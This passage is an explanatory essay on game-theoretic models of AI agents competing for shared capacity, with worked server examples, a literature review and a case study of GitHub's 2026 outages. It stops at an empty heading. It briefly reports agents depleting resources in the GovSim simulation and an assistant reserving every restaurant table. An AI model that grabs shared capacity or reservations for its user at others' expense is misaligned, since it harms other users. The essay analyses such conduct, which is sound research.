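# Congestion games and the tragedy of the commons as models of AI agents competing for shared capacity

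## Shared capacity and the two models

Congestion games and the tragedy of the commons are two models from game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide. Both describe what happens when several parties use one limited resource and each considers only its own result. Economists have used them to study pastures, fisheries, roads and communication networks. They also apply to AI agents, programs that work towards a goal by repeatedly planning a step, carrying it out with software tools and observing the outcome. Many agents can depend on the same server, request quota or power supply. These are examples of shared capacity, a limited resource where one agent's use leaves less or worse service for the others.

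### Ten agents and one server

Take ten AI agents that send jobs to one server. The server can handle ten jobs a minute without delay. Each agent sends either one job a minute or two, and a job is worth 10 points to the agent that sends it. Above ten jobs the server slows down for everybody, and each job over the limit costs every agent 1.5 points in lost time. (The figures are only an illustration.)

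In game theory, a player is whoever makes a decision. Here each agent is a player, but a player can also be an operator who runs several agents. If one company sets the rate for five of the ten agents, the game has six players. An action is one of the options open to a player, here one job or two. The payoff is what a player ends up with once all have acted, here the points from its jobs minus the points it loses to delay. The server's load X is the total number of jobs from all agents, its capacity C is ten, and its overload is X − C.

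If every agent sends one job, each earns 10 points. If one agent switches to two, it earns 20 points but loses 1.5, leaving it with 18.5, while the other nine drop to 8.5 each. Sending two jobs is this agent's best response, meaning the action that earns it the most given what the others are doing. It is also a dominant strategy, meaning it is the best response whatever the others do. When k of the other agents send two jobs, an agent gets 10 − 1.5k points by sending one and 20 − 1.5(k + 1) by sending two, so sending two earns it 8.5 points more for every k.

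The same comparison holds for all ten agents, so all ten send two jobs and each earns 5 points. An agent that alone went back to one job would earn −3.5. All ten sending two jobs is therefore a Nash equilibrium, a set of actions in which every agent plays a best response, so none gains by changing alone. Yet each agent earned twice as much when all of them sent one job.

| Agents that send two jobs | Load X | Overload X − C | Payoff from sending one | Payoff from sending two | Total for all ten |
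|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 10 | 0 | 10 | – | 100 |
| one | 11 | 1 | 8.5 | 18.5 | 95 |
| five | 15 | 5 | 2.5 | 12.5 | 75 |
| all ten | 20 | 10 | – | 5 | 50 |

The best total outcome is the set of actions with the highest sum of payoffs. Here that sum is 100 points, with one job per agent. The agents don't reach it because of an externality, a harm that falls on someone other than the one who causes it. Each job over the limit does 15 points of harm, of which its sender bears 1.5 and the other nine agents bear 13.5. The sender gains 10 points and loses only 1.5, so it sends the job even though the total harm exceeds the gain.

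A textbook chapter on the website of the FAO, the United Nations' food and agriculture agency, describes two herdsmen who each put one or two animals on common land. Each earns $5 if both graze one animal and $4 if both graze two. If only one holds back, he earns $3 and the other earns $6. Grazing two animals is therefore the dominant strategy. The chapter treats this game as only a first approximation, because in most commons the amount that pays best depends on how much the others take. There is then no dominant strategy, and the modeller has to look for the Nash equilibrium directly.

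### How much to take, and where to go

The idea behind the commons model goes back to W. F. Lloyd, who lectured at Oxford in 1832 and printed the text a year later as *Two lectures on the checks to population*. Lloyd wanted to know why cattle on common land were "so puny and stunted" when those in the enclosed fields alongside were not. He reasoned that a farmer who adds a cow to his own full field gains nothing, because it eats grass his other cows would have eaten. On a common, the extra cow eats grass that would have gone to everybody's animals, so its owner bears only a small part of the loss. Lloyd granted that a common also has a saturation point, but at a higher number of cattle, so neighbours who opened their fully stocked fields into one common would start adding more.

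The ecologist Garrett Hardin named the problem in "The Tragedy of the Commons", a 1968 article in *Science*. In his example, herdsmen share a pasture open to all, and each keeps adding animals because he gets all of the gain but shares the damage with everyone else. Hardin allowed that this arrangement could work for centuries, as long as war, poaching and disease kept the herds well below what the land could support. In this model, each user decides how much to take from a single resource, so the server with ten agents is a commons.

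Hardin's phrase "open to all" conflates two situations that the FAO chapter distinguishes. Under open access, anyone may use the resource in any amount, without rules or a price, and newcomers keep arriving as long as they gain by joining. Under common property, a definite group uses the resource and can exclude outsiders, and each member knows that its own behaviour affects the result. A company server on which ten agents have accounts is closer to common property. A public website that any program may call without limit is open access, and even the number of players is unknown.

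In the other model, the agents choose which resource to use. Rosenthal (1973), in *A class of games possessing pure-strategy Nash equilibria*, described what are now called congestion games. Each player picks from a set of resources, such as roads or network links, and the cost of each resource depends only on how many players use it. He proved that every such game has at least one Nash equilibrium in which no player randomises.

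Suppose each of the ten agents has one job and chooses between two servers. On the fast server, the wait in minutes equals the number of agents there, and on the slow one it is twice the number. With seven agents on the fast server and three on the slow one, the waits are 7 and 6 minutes. An agent that switched in either direction would wait 8, so no agent gains by moving and the split is an equilibrium. Neither server is a dominant strategy, because the better choice depends on where the others are. The total wait is 67 minutes, the lowest of any split, so selfish choice wastes no time in this example, though it can with other waiting times. The equilibrium doesn't determine which seven agents get the fast server. There are 120 possible assignments, all equally stable, and agents that decide at the same moment without communicating may well not reach any of them.

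### How the commons model reached AI

In a workshop paper, *The Tragedy of the Commons and Distributed AI Systems*, Turner (1993) argued that rational agents who use a shared resource near its capacity doom it, and that AI agents would do the same. He discussed three remedies: conventions, private ownership of the resource, and "mutual coercion mutually agreed upon", Hardin's phrase for limits that users impose on themselves. Turner's diagnosis is too general. If a job over the limit took 12 points from every agent instead of 1.5, an agent would lose 2 points by sending a second job, so none would, even though the server would be running exactly at capacity. For the tragedy to occur, each agent's own share of the harm must also be smaller than its gain, which is the dilution condition.

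Hogg's *Social Dilemmas in Computational Ecosystems* (1995) found that the problem can persist even when a single designer builds all the agents for a common purpose. Agents can fail to sustain cooperation because they act on local, late or uncertain information, not only because their interests conflict.

In *Social Pathologies of Adaptive Agents*, Jensen and Lesser (2002) work through an example similar to the server above. Ten agents share a processor with a capacity of 100 units. Switching between their tasks uses 2 units per agent, which leaves 80 for useful work, or exactly the 8 units each agent needs. When an eleventh agent joins, switching takes 22 units and only 78 remain. If the processor divides these equally, the newcomer gains about 7.1 units and the other ten lose a total of about 9.1. The difference is the 2 units used by the extra switching. Without that extra switching,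 the newcomer would take capacity from the others but the total useful work would stay the same, so crowding is wasteful only if it uses something up itself. Jensen and Lesser also point to the opposite case, a "blessing of the commons", in which agents post their findings to a shared store and each agent's effort helps the rest.

Interest widened when companies began to deploy agents built on large language models. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) sorts the failures of groups of agents into miscoordination, conflict and collusion. It counts the depletion of a common resource as conflict, using the word broadly to cover cases where agents with different goals reach one outcome when another would be better for some of them and worse for none. The server at twenty jobs a minute fits this definition because all ten agents would gain by returning to ten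 jobs. At eleven jobs, the total payoff is already 5 points lower than at ten, but the case doesn't fit because any change would leave the one agent that sends two jobs worse off.

Hammond and colleagues argue that technical, legal and social obstacles have so far held selfish behaviour in check, and that AI can remove them. For example, an assistant could reserve a table at every restaurant in town within minutes and let its user cancel all but one later. Companies might soon have agents use or manage communication networks, web services, roads and natural resources. Hammond and colleagues expect that, without some way of governing the agents, a few powerful actors could exhaust these resources or shut others out. This is a forecast for web services, and their evidence of depletion comes mainly from GovSim, a simulation in which language models managed fish, pasture and pollution and often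 depleted the resource. They also say AI could help by monitoring agreements or mediating between the parties.

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework that the Gradient Institute prepared for the Australian government and published in August 2026, addresses who could limit agents' use of shared capacity. The failures it covers include agent populations that "capture shared infrastructure". It distinguishes three settings by how much common governance the agents have. If one organisation runs all ten agents on the server, it can order each to send one job. If several organisations have agreed on rules for a shared environment, none of them can do this alone, so a limit has to come from the agreement. In open environments, no authority governs all the agents, and the only limits are those the server's owner can enforce on access to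 it.

### The questions for a modeller

Anyone who claims that AI agents will overuse some resource needs to answer six questions in order, because each answer depends on the ones before it.

1. What is the game? The modeller has to say who decides, which actions are open to them, how much the resource can carry and who bears the harm when it is overloaded. A server that delays only the agent responsible for the excess gives a different game from one that delays everybody.
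2. Does taking the maximum pay? This is a comparison between an agent's gain from one more unit and its own share of the harm.
3. Where do the agents settle? A dominant strategy gives the answer at once. Otherwise the modeller looks for a set of actions that no agent would leave alone, and there may be several, as with the two servers.
4. What is lost? The total at the equilibrium has to be set against the best total possible. The single server yields 50 points out of 100, whereas the two servers lose nothing.
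5. Do real agents behave this way? Perolat, Leibo and colleagues, researchers at DeepMind and the University of Liverpool, observed in 2017 that human societies sometimes escape a tragedy that theory predicts for them. AI agents raise a further doubt, because many of them may be copies of one model. As Hammond and colleagues note, some decision theorists hold that an agent facing near-copies of itself should expect them to choose as it does, and then restraint can be the rational choice. Numbers matter as well: Johnson (2026), in *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, finds that the ratio of capacity to population decides whether more sophisticated agents help or harm.
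6. What should change? Jensen and Lesser name prices as a common solution, since a price can charge each agent for the cost it causes to others. On the single server, a charge of 9 points for each job over the limit, payable by the agent that sends it, would be enough: the second job would then bring its sender 10 points and cost it 10.5.

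## Describing a real service as a game, with GitHub as the example

To treat a real service as a game, a modeller has to find out who decides, what they can choose, whether the capacity renews, what happens at overload and who bears the consequences. The answers determine whether the service is a commons, a congestion game or neither. GitHub is a website where developers store software and work on it together. It is a good test case because it attributes much of its growth in 2026 to AI agents and publishes a monthly account of problems with its service.

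### The five questions

| Question | Possible answer | What goes into the model |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides? | Each agent, for a different owner | One player per agent |
| | One operator, for many agents | One player per operator, with its agents' payoffs added together |
| | A customer who sets a budget, or a vendor who sets the defaults | That customer or vendor as the player |
| What can they choose? | How much to use | A commons game |
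| | Which of several resources to use | A congestion game |
| | Only whether to take part | An entry game |
| Does the capacity renew? | Yes, every period | The same game, played afresh each period |
| | No, or only slowly | A dynamic game, in which today's use reduces tomorrow's supply |
| What happens at overload? | Slowdown | A delay cost that rises with the load |
| | Throttling (the owner limits what it accepts from each user) | A cap on each player's action |
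| | Random rejection | A chance of C/X that a request succeeds |
| | Collapse | A threshold above which payoffs fall to almost nothing |
| Who bears the cost? | All users | A penalty divided among all players |
| | Only those on the same resource | A congestion game |
| | Only whoever causes it | No game, because each decision stands alone |
| | People who make no decision in the game | A loss that counts in the total but in no player's payoff |

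The way a server handles overload can determine whether overuse lowers the total. In the example of ten agents and one server, the server slows down when all ten agents send two jobs, and their total falls from 100 points to 50. If the server instead kept completing ten jobs a minute and rejected the rest at random, with no points lost for a rejection, an agent would still gain by sending two jobs while the others sent one. It would average about 18.2 points, and each of the others about 9.1. But if all ten sent the maximum of two, each would complete one job on average and earn 10 points, so the total would still be 100.

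If the server collapses when overloaded, the outcome depends on where the agents start. Say the server handles up to 15 jobs without delay and completes none above that. The agents can settle with five sending two jobs and five sending one, for a total of 150 points. They can also get stuck with all ten sending two and earning nothing, because if only one agent cuts back to one job, the server still has 19 jobs, which is over its limit.

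### Growth and outages at GitHub in 2026

On GitHub, a repository holds a project's files, a commit is a saved set of changes, and a pull request is a proposal to merge changes into the project. GitHub Actions runs automated jobs such as tests. Copilot, GitHub's AI assistant, includes an agent that works on code by itself.

In October 2025, GitHub began carrying out a plan to increase its capacity tenfold (GitHub, 2026). By February 2026, it had concluded that it needed to design for thirty times its current scale. It said the main driver was a change in how people build software, and that "agentic development workflows have accelerated sharply" since the second half of December. By late April, monthly activity had peaked at 90 million merged pull requests, 1.4 billion commits and 20 million new repositories.

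Four months later the figures were about 130 million, 2.9 billion and 24 million, according to GitHub's *The August 17 outage, and the work ahead* (2026). Completed Actions runs rose from between 15 and 30 million early in the year to about 115 million in August. These are probably daily counts, since the curve dips every week. By then GitHub had added more than 3 million processor cores and installed as much hardware in its existing data centres as the available power allowed.

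GitHub's totals don't separate agents from people. The news site Claw Times (2026) reports a third-hand count, credited to The Information, of more than 17 million pull requests opened by agents in March 2026, up from about 4 million in September 2025. Even if developers had merged all of these, agents' pull requests would make up only about a fifth of the 90 million merged in the peak month. But the count may well miss agents that work under a person's account. Agents could plausibly be the main driver, but nobody outside GitHub can check that from these numbers.

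GitHub's availability reports for April through August 2026 cover 38 incidents. At least eleven of them were caused partly by load or by a rate limit, which caps how many requests a user may send in a given time.

| Date | What ran short | What set it off | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 9 (two incidents) | API calls available to Copilot's coding agent | A bug that applied one installation's rate limit to all users, and a surge in requests after a client update | About 84% of new agent sessions delayed, by up to 54 minutes |
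| April 27 | Load balancers in front of search | Scraping from over 600,000 internet addresses | Up to 65% of searches failed |
| May 4 | Database connections | A routine database change that ran into the weekly traffic peak | Up to 1.3% of requests failed |
| May 5 | An internal limit on loading images for new virtual machines | GitHub adding machines | About 13.5% of jobs on standard machines failed |
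| June 8 | Servers for signed-out visitors | Abusive automated traffic | About 17% of signed-out requests to the affected pages timed out |
| June 25 | The service for background jobs | Faulty host machines and a traffic spike | Delays of up to 7 minutes |
| July 9 | The part of a database that served the busiest job type | Overload, with failed synchronisation between regions | About 8% of runs more than 5 minutes late, 2% never started |
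| August 6 | Actions services already near their limit | A routine deployment that briefly took capacity away | Actions disrupted for over 10 hours |
| August 17 | Load balancers in one data centre | A new traffic peak and a component that failed to scale up | Most of GitHub disrupted, in all for over 7 hours |
| August 26 | A database behind Actions | A burst of events during the daily peak | Late and failed runs for almost 3 hours |

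Most of the other incidents had ordinary causes, such as an expired certificate, a deleted address record, a wrongly suspended account or an outage at a supplier of AI models. Incidents fell from ten in April to five in August, although commits doubled over the same period. Three of the ten in April involved load, as did three of the five in August.

GitHub calls the outages of August 6 and 17 capacity failures "at their core" and says that no code or configuration change caused either. Its August report adds that software bugs made both harder to recover from. On August 6, the machines that run jobs kept retrying jobs that GitHub had already revoked. On August 17, Copilot's client software repeated failed requests in a loop, which added traffic while the service was recovering. In explaining the August 26 incident, GitHub admits that its shared infrastructure had not kept up with the growth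 of Actions.

GitHub also changed how it enforces its limits. By June it handled about 97% of API rate limiting at the gateway, where requests enter, so those checks no longer used capacity on the servers that answer requests. It tested dropping low-priority database queries on 5% of real traffic. After the scraping in April it added controls to restrict anonymous users, and after the August outages it began to apply consistent limits on retries between its own services. On August 26 engineers had to throttle incoming work by hand and at first set the throttle too high, so GitHub plans to automate the throttling. GitHub announced no new quota for ordinary registered users in its monthly reports.

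GitHub also announced changes to Copilot's individual plans starting June 1, including a new plan called Max. Copilot plans set what customers pay for Copilot, but they don't charge for commits or searches by other companies' agents.

### Is GitHub a commons?

A player on GitHub could be a developer, a company with many agents, a scraper without an account or a vendor whose software sets the request rate. By April 9, the client update had raised requests to one internal endpoint three- to fourfold. Whoever wrote the update made the relevant decision, so a model that treats every user as a player would attribute the increase to a motive that no user had.

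Most of these players choose how much to use. GitHub decides which data centre handles a request, so the commons model fits better than a congestion game. That would change if developers could easily move their projects between GitHub and a competitor, because they would then be choosing between resources.

The capacity renews each second, and it also grows over time. GitHub reported in May that it had more than doubled its effective capacity in four months. C is fixed over a single busy hour, when the users are the only players, but over a year it depends on what GitHub builds, which makes GitHub a player too.

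GitHub has failed under overload in every way listed in the table. In June signed-out requests timed out, in July jobs started late, in August engineers throttled Actions, and on August 17 an overload in one data centre spread to services across the site. The constant penalty per job used in the server example describes this poorly. On August 6 the Actions services had been running close to their limits, and the loss of a few servers set off failures across several clusters. The harm from one more request is therefore close to zero for most of the day but very large when the service is near its limit. Retries make the harm rise even faster, because each failure creates new load.

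Who suffers from congestion depends on how GitHub has divided its systems. On June 8, abusive traffic hit servers reserved for signed-out visitors, and signed-in users noticed nothing. On April 27, scrapers and paying customers shared the load balancers for search, so the customers lost results too.

This shows an externality, since some users' traffic harmed others. A tragedy of the commons also requires players to send requests that do more harm than they are worth, and to do so because most of the harm falls on others. The scraping in April comes closest. The scraper designed the traffic to get around GitHub's rate limits, and it made up 30% of the day's searches, all within four hours. But GitHub doesn't identify the source as AI agents, and nobody has published what the data was worth to the scraper.

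The growth in commits is weaker evidence. If the additional commits are worth more than the machines needed to process them, the right response is to buy more machines, and the outages show only that GitHub bought them too late. Commits per merged pull request rose from about 16 in April to 22 in August. This could mean each finished piece of work now puts more load on GitHub, or only that agents save their changes in smaller steps.

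Comparing GitHub with its competitors would help explain its outages. Gergely, in *The Pulse*, a newsletter for software engineers, cites a third-party tracker that put GitHub's reliability at 86% in April, and asks why AI load broke GitHub and not other vendors. If other code hosts handled similar growth without similar outages, GitHub's design and planning would explain more of the outages than its users' incentives do.

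### The data that would decide it

We could tell whether agents overuse GitHub if we knew what a request is worth to its sender, how much delay it causes others, and what the sender pays for it.

Suppose an agent searches GitHub at the busiest hour of the day. The search costs its owner nothing and causes other users 5 cents' worth of delay in total. If the result is worth 2 cents to the owner, the search is overuse, and the owner will make it anyway because hardly any of the 5 cents falls on him. If the result is worth 10 cents, the same search is worth making even though it slows others down. A price of 5 cents would stop the 2-cent search and let the 10-cent search through. At a quiet hour the delay is close to zero, and neither search is overuse. (These amounts are invented, and they leave out GitHub's own cost of running the search.)

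The owner's share of the delay is likely to be tiny. ITPro's *The GitHub outage explained* puts the number of GitHub users at 225 million, and if the delay fell equally on all of them, each would bear less than a hundred-millionth of it. Active users bear more than that because most users are idle at any given moment, and a company with thousands of agents bears more than a hobbyist. Even so, most users bear little more than the price of their own requests, if there is one.

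GitHub could measure the delay from its own logs by comparing response times at different loads, separately for each service and hour. A monthly average would hide the peaks, when the harm occurs. The price is the easiest of the three to find, as long as the modeller uses the price of one additional request. Under a monthly subscription with unlimited requests, that price is zero.

The gain is the hardest to observe. For example, GitHub could estimate it by charging for searches at busy hours and comparing usage before and after, since customers would drop searches that are worth less to them than the price. Growth of the site would also change usage, so GitHub would need a comparison group of customers whose price changed later or not at all.

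### Hoarding of GPU memory

He, Chen and colleagues (2026) make a related claim about the computers that run AI models. In *Token Economics for LLM Agents*, a survey of research on the cost of tokens (the fragments of text that language models read and write), they describe customers who share one provider's machines as competing for the memory of GPUs, the processors that run the models. When some customers hoard memory, others have to wait, which the survey calls a "computational tragedy of the commons".

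The survey contains no measurement of this. To support the claim, someone would have to record how much memory each tenant occupies without needing it, and how much longer the others wait as a result. The survey does include figures on demand. Weekly volume on OpenRouter, a platform through which customers reach many models, rose from 0.4 trillion tokens in December 2024 to 27 trillion in March 2026. Like GitHub's commit figures, these show growth but not whether the additional use was worth its cost.

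On a typical hosted service, the provider's software decides who gets memory, assigning it to requests and freeing it afterwards. A customer can send long texts or many requests at once, but cannot simply keep the memory. Hoarding is easier to imagine inside a company where teams reserve whole GPUs and hold on to them even when idle, for fear of not getting them back if they release them.

The mathematical model in the survey doesn't settle the matter either, because it isn't a game. He and colleagues minimise the total cost of the whole system, which is the sum of production, delay, transaction and compliance costs. They require that the load assigned to each provider stay within its capacity:

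Σ aᵢ ≤ Cap

Here aᵢ is the load from request i, and Cap is the provider's capacity. This is the problem of a planner who controls every request, and its solution is the best total outcome. To find out what selfish tenants would do, a modeller would have to give each tenant its own payoff and look for best responses. The modeller would also have to drop the capacity limit, because it rules out overload by assumption.

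The survey is more useful on what to measure. He and colleagues point out that two requests with the same number of tokens can delay others by very different amounts, depending on when they arrive, whether they come in bursts and how much of the work the provider has stored from earlier requests. A flat price per token therefore cannot reflect the delay a request causes, and a modeller cannot infer that delay from the token count alone.

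### Two errors of specification

A common error is to treat each agent as a player when an operator makes the decisions. Suppose a single company runs all ten agents on the example server and collects all their payoffs. For the company, a job over the limit adds 10 points and takes away 15, so it sets every agent to one job and earns 100. A modeller who treats each agent as a player would instead predict twenty jobs and a total of 50 points. The company's agents could still overload the server if they acted on late or wrong information, as Hogg found, but better information would fix that.

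The scraping of April 27 shows the same error on a larger scale. The requests came from more than 600,000 addresses, but all carried matching information about the sender, which suggests a single operator. Treating each address as a player would make one user who produced 30% of a day's searches look like a huge number of users who each produced almost none. The opposite mistake would be to count a company account as one player when ten teams share it and each answers only for its own results.

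The other error is to treat a renewing capacity as a stock. A fishery is a stock, because fish caught today cannot breed and next year's catch is smaller. The example server can do ten jobs every minute, however many the agents sent the minute before. If a modeller described this as a supply of 600 jobs for the hour and the agents sent twenty jobs a minute, the supply in the model would run out after half an hour. The real server would instead be slow for the whole hour and return to normal as soon as the agents cut back. Using the stock model, a modeller would also wrongly advise agents to hold back at night to save capacity for the morning, even though capacity left unused at night cannot be used later.

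Unfinished work can carry over from one period to the next even when capacity doesn't. Suppose a server handles ten jobs a minute and queues the excess. If agents send twenty jobs a minute for ten minutes, 100 jobs are left waiting. If the agents then drop to five new jobs a minute, the server needs another twenty minutes to clear the queue. GitHub had to work through such backlogs after several of its outages. A model of these outages has to include the queue carried over between periods, but it doesn't need a shrinking capacity.

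GitHub does have stocks. Every new review thread on a pull request used up a number from a fixed range, and on May 6 one of its database tables reached the end of that range. Almost every attempt to start a thread then failed for nearly four hours, until GitHub changed the table to allow larger numbers. Waiting for a quieter time of day would not have helped.

Some resources can be modelled as either a stock or a renewing resource, depending on the period studied. If ten agents share a quota of 600 API calls an hour, each call leaves fewer for the others until the hour ends, so an agent has a reason to make its calls early. The quota is full again at the start of the next hour, however much they used. A model of a single hour therefore needs to treat the quota as a stock, while a model of a month can treat it as renewing.

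## When taking the maximum is the best response

Once the players and their actions are clear, the modeller can compare what an agent gains from one more unit with the share of the resulting harm that falls on that agent. Hardin made this comparison in words. Expressing it in algebra gives a checkable condition and shows for which kinds of harm it fails.

### Hardin's herdsman

Hardin put a herdsman's gain from adding one more animal at nearly +1, and his share of the damage from overgrazing at only a fraction of −1. The sum is positive, so he adds the animal. He and every other herdsman keep adding animals by the same reasoning until the pasture is ruined.

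Hardin's figures alone don't produce ruin. If an extra animal brings in 1 and does total damage of 1, the herdsmen together are no worse off than before. A tragedy requires the total damage to be larger than the gain.

Hayakawa (2015), in *The Tragedy of the Commons*, argues that Hardin was wrong to conclude that each herdsman will keep as many cattle as possible. This objection holds when the gain from each further animal shrinks as the herd grows, but not, as Hayakawa claims, even when the gain always exceeds the herdsman's share of the damage, because he should then keep adding animals. In Hayakawa's model, each new animal lowers the value of all the cattle on the pasture, including those its owner already has, so a herdsman with a large herd eventually stops adding more. A newcomer has no cattle that could lose value, so he still gains by starting a herd. Hayakawa therefore attributes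 the ruin to the growing number of herdsmen.

### The linear game

The simplest version leaves out falling yields. Suppose N agents share a resource, and agent i takes an amount xᵢ between 0 and a maximum m. Each unit brings its user a gain of b and does total harm of c, which all N agents share equally. If X is the load, the payoff of agent i is

b·xᵢ − (c/N)·X

The load includes the agent's own xᵢ, so one more unit changes its payoff by

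b − c/N

This expression does not depend on what the other agents do. If b is greater than c/N, each unit an agent takes leaves it better off, so taking the maximum, m, is a dominant strategy. If b is less than c/N, taking nothing is a dominant strategy.

The N payoffs sum to (b − c)·X, so the group gains from a unit only if b is greater than c.

| Gain from one unit | Best for the agent | Best for the group |
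|---|---|---|
| b is below c/N | nothing | nothing |
| b is between c/N and c | the maximum | nothing |
| b is above c | the maximum | the maximum |

Only the middle row describes a tragedy of the commons. In the bottom row, agents also take all they can, but their use is worth more than the harm it does, so a limit would make the group worse off.

The requirement that b exceed c/N is called the dilution condition here, though this is not an established term. Several fields use the same comparison. Economists say that the private cost of an action is below its benefit while the social cost is above it. In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson argued that large groups tend to fail at providing things that benefit all their members, because each member receives so little of what its own contribution produces. In research on public spending, the "law of 1/n" is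 the prediction that spending rises with the number of electoral districts, since each of n districts gets the whole benefit of a local project but pays only 1/n of the taxes for it.

In this example, an agent gains b = 1 from each unit it takes, each unit causes c = 5 of harm split equally among all agents, and no agent can take more than m = 10 units. With four agents, an agent bears 1.25 of the harm from each unit it takes, which is more than it gains, so nobody takes anything. With ten agents, it bears only 0.5, so each agent takes 10 units. The load is then 100, and every agent gains 10 and loses 50, for a payoff of −40. They would all have had 0 if nobody had taken anything. But an agent that stops alone gets −45, because it gives up its gain of 10 and still bears a tenth of the harm from the other 90 units.

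| Agents | Own share of the harm from one unit | Each takes | Payoff of each | Payoff of one that stops alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.25 | 0 | 0 | – |
| 5 | 1.00 | any amount | depends on the load | – |
| 6 | 0.83 | 10 | −40 | −41.7 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 10 | −40 | −45 |
| 100 | 0.05 | 10 | −40 | −49.5 |

Going from five agents to six changes the outcome sharply, but after that each agent's payoff stays at −40 however many join. Holding back alone lowers an agent's payoff by more as the group grows, from 1.7 points with six agents to 9.5 with a hundred.

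When only one of the ten agents stops, it also falls behind the others, whose scores rise to −35 because of its restraint. Hardin distrusted appeals to conscience for a related reason. According to Hayakawa's summary, he thought such appeals start a selection process that may eliminate conscience from the population. An operator that keeps the highest-scoring agents and replaces the rest would be running such a process, even if unintentionally.

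*Social Impact*, a section of an AI textbook, has a version in which 100 people choose between driving and walking. Driving gives a person 10 units of utility and does 100 units of harm to the environment, or 1 per person. Walking gives 1 unit and does no harm. Before counting the harm from other people's cars, a driver ends up with 9 and a walker with 1. So everyone drives, and the total is 1,000 − 10,000 = −9,000, or −90 each. (The textbook omits both minus signs.) The gain b is 9 here, because a driver gives up the 1 unit from walking. With only eleven people, each driver would bear about 9.1 units of the harm from their own car, which is more than the gain of 9, so everyone would walk.

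### Does another agent dilute the harm?

In the linear game, new agents reduce each agent's share of the harm because the total harm from a unit stays at c. For some other resources, the total harm grows as agents join. On the server with ten agents, each job over the limit made every agent lose 1.5 points. With more agents, the sender still loses 1.5 points, but the total harm is larger because each new agent also has to wait.

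An agent gains 10 points from its second job and loses 1.5, so it sends the job in a group of any size. The number of agents instead determines whether the job benefits the group. With six agents, a job over the limit does 9 points of harm in total, so sending it is still good for the group, but with seven it does 10.5 points of harm, which is more than the agent gains.

A modeller needs to know how an extra job affects the other agents sharing a server. If it displaces one other job, the total harm is about one job, however many agents share the server. If it delays every agent's work by a second, the total harm grows with the number of agents, but the agent that sent the job still loses only one second.

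The harm may also start only when the load exceeds the capacity C, as it does on that server. An agent then gains b from each unit below capacity and b − c/N from each unit above it. The dilution condition is unchanged, so taking the maximum is still a dominant strategy if b − c/N is positive. The best load for the group, however, is now C instead of zero. With ten agents, the values above and a capacity of 50, each agent would get 5 if they stopped at capacity, but they take 100 units and each get −15.

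### Unequal shares and ownership

Harm rarely falls on everyone equally. If agent i bears a fraction sᵢ of the harm, it loses sᵢ·c for each unit it takes, so it takes the maximum when sᵢ is below b/c. With b = 1 and c = 5, an agent takes the maximum if it bears less than 20% of the harm and nothing if it bears more.

Taking the maximum can stop being the best response when one operator owns several agents. Suppose an operator owns three of the ten agents and collects their payoffs. Each unit that one of the three takes gains the operator 1 point but loses it 3 × 0.5 = 1.5 points, so it keeps all three at zero. The other seven agents, each with its own owner, still take 10 each. The load falls from 100 to 70, and the operator loses 105 points instead of 120.

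Each of the seven small owners goes from −40 to −25, a gain of 15, which is as much as the operator gains on all three of its agents together. Olson noticed this pattern in groups with unequal members and called it the "exploitation" of the great by the small.

The same holds for Lloyd's extra cow. In the passage the FAO chapter reprints, he divides the loss among the cattle "in proportion to their number", so a farmer who owned a third of the herd would bear a third of the loss. The number of agents on a resource can therefore be a poor guide to how much they will take. If two operators own five agents each, both bear half the harm and neither takes anything. A hundred agents with a different owner each will take the maximum, but an operator who owned 21 of them would hold its own agents back.

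The harm can also fall on people outside the game. The four agents in the earlier example took nothing because each bore 1.25 of the harm from every unit taken. If outsiders bear 40% of that harm, each agent's share drops to 0.75 and each takes 10 units, so dilution doesn't require a large group. Each agent ends up with 10 − 30 = −20, and all four would still gain by agreeing to stop.

If outsiders bear 90% of the harm, the four agents together bear only 0.5 per unit and gain 1. Taking the maximum is then best for them as a group too. Better cooperation among the agents wouldn't help, because they have no reason to agree on a limit. Any restraint has to come from the people harmed or from someone acting for them.

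Agents also gain different amounts from each job. If one agent's jobs are worth 6 points each and every job does 5 points of harm, the group does best when that agent keeps running its jobs. An equal limit on all agents would restrict useful jobs along with wasteful ones.

### A penalty that grows faster than the overload

In the linear game the hundredth unit does as much harm as the first. Overloaded systems often get worse at an increasing rate, and a common way to model this is to square the overload. For loads above capacity, let the total penalty be

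λ(X − C)²

where λ sets how severe it is, and let all N agents share it equally. One more unit then costs each agent about

2λ(X − C)/N

This share still has N in the denominator, but the overload in the numerator grows as more agents take large amounts. If all of them take the maximum, the load is Nm and each agent's share is 2λ(m − C/N). With a fixed capacity, this share rises towards 2λm as N grows, whereas the share in the linear game fell towards zero.

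Each agent adds units until its own share of the harm from one more unit equals b, so the overload at the Nash equilibrium is bN/(2λ). The group does best when the full harm from one more unit equals b, which gives an overload of b/(2λ). The equilibrium overload is therefore N times the best one.

The agents may be unable to reach that level, because the load can't exceed Nm. They all take the maximum when the calculated load is at least that large, so when C + bN/(2λ) ≥ Nm. Dividing by N and rearranging gives

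m − C/N ≤ b/(2λ)

The left side is the overload per agent if everyone takes the maximum, and the right side is the best overload for the whole group.

For example, let b = 1, m = 10, C = 50 and λ = 0.25. The best overload is 2, and the maximum binds when N is at most 6.25.

| Agents | Equilibrium load | Overload | Average taken per agent | Average payoff | Best possible average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
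| 6 | 60 | 10 | 10 | 5.8 | 8.5 |
| 10 | 70 | 20 | 7 | −3 | 5.1 |
| 20 | 90 | 40 | 4.5 | −15.5 | 2.6 |

In a group of six, each agent takes the maximum, while in groups of ten or twenty each takes less. This reverses the pattern in the linear game, where agents in the small group held back and those in the large group took the maximum. The larger groups here still lose far more, so a tragedy can occur without any agent taking the maximum, and a modeller who tested only for maximum use would miss it.

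With ten agents, taking the maximum is no longer a dominant strategy either. If the other nine take 5 each, the tenth does best by taking 10. If they take 10 each, the overload is already 40 and the tenth agent would lose 2 points by taking another unit, so it takes nothing. In equilibrium the total load must be 70, but the agents can divide it in different ways. For example, if seven agents take 10 each and three take nothing, no agent would gain by changing alone. The seven would get 0 points each and the other three −10 each.

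These results depend on measuring overload in absolute units. Suppose instead that capacity is five units per agent and that everyone's delay depends on overload as a percentage of capacity. As the system grows, one extra job raises that percentage by less, so each agent's own share of the harm shrinks towards zero and dilution returns. The modeller therefore has to find out whether ten excess jobs do as much damage on a system built for five thousand as on one built for fifty.

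### Collapse at a threshold

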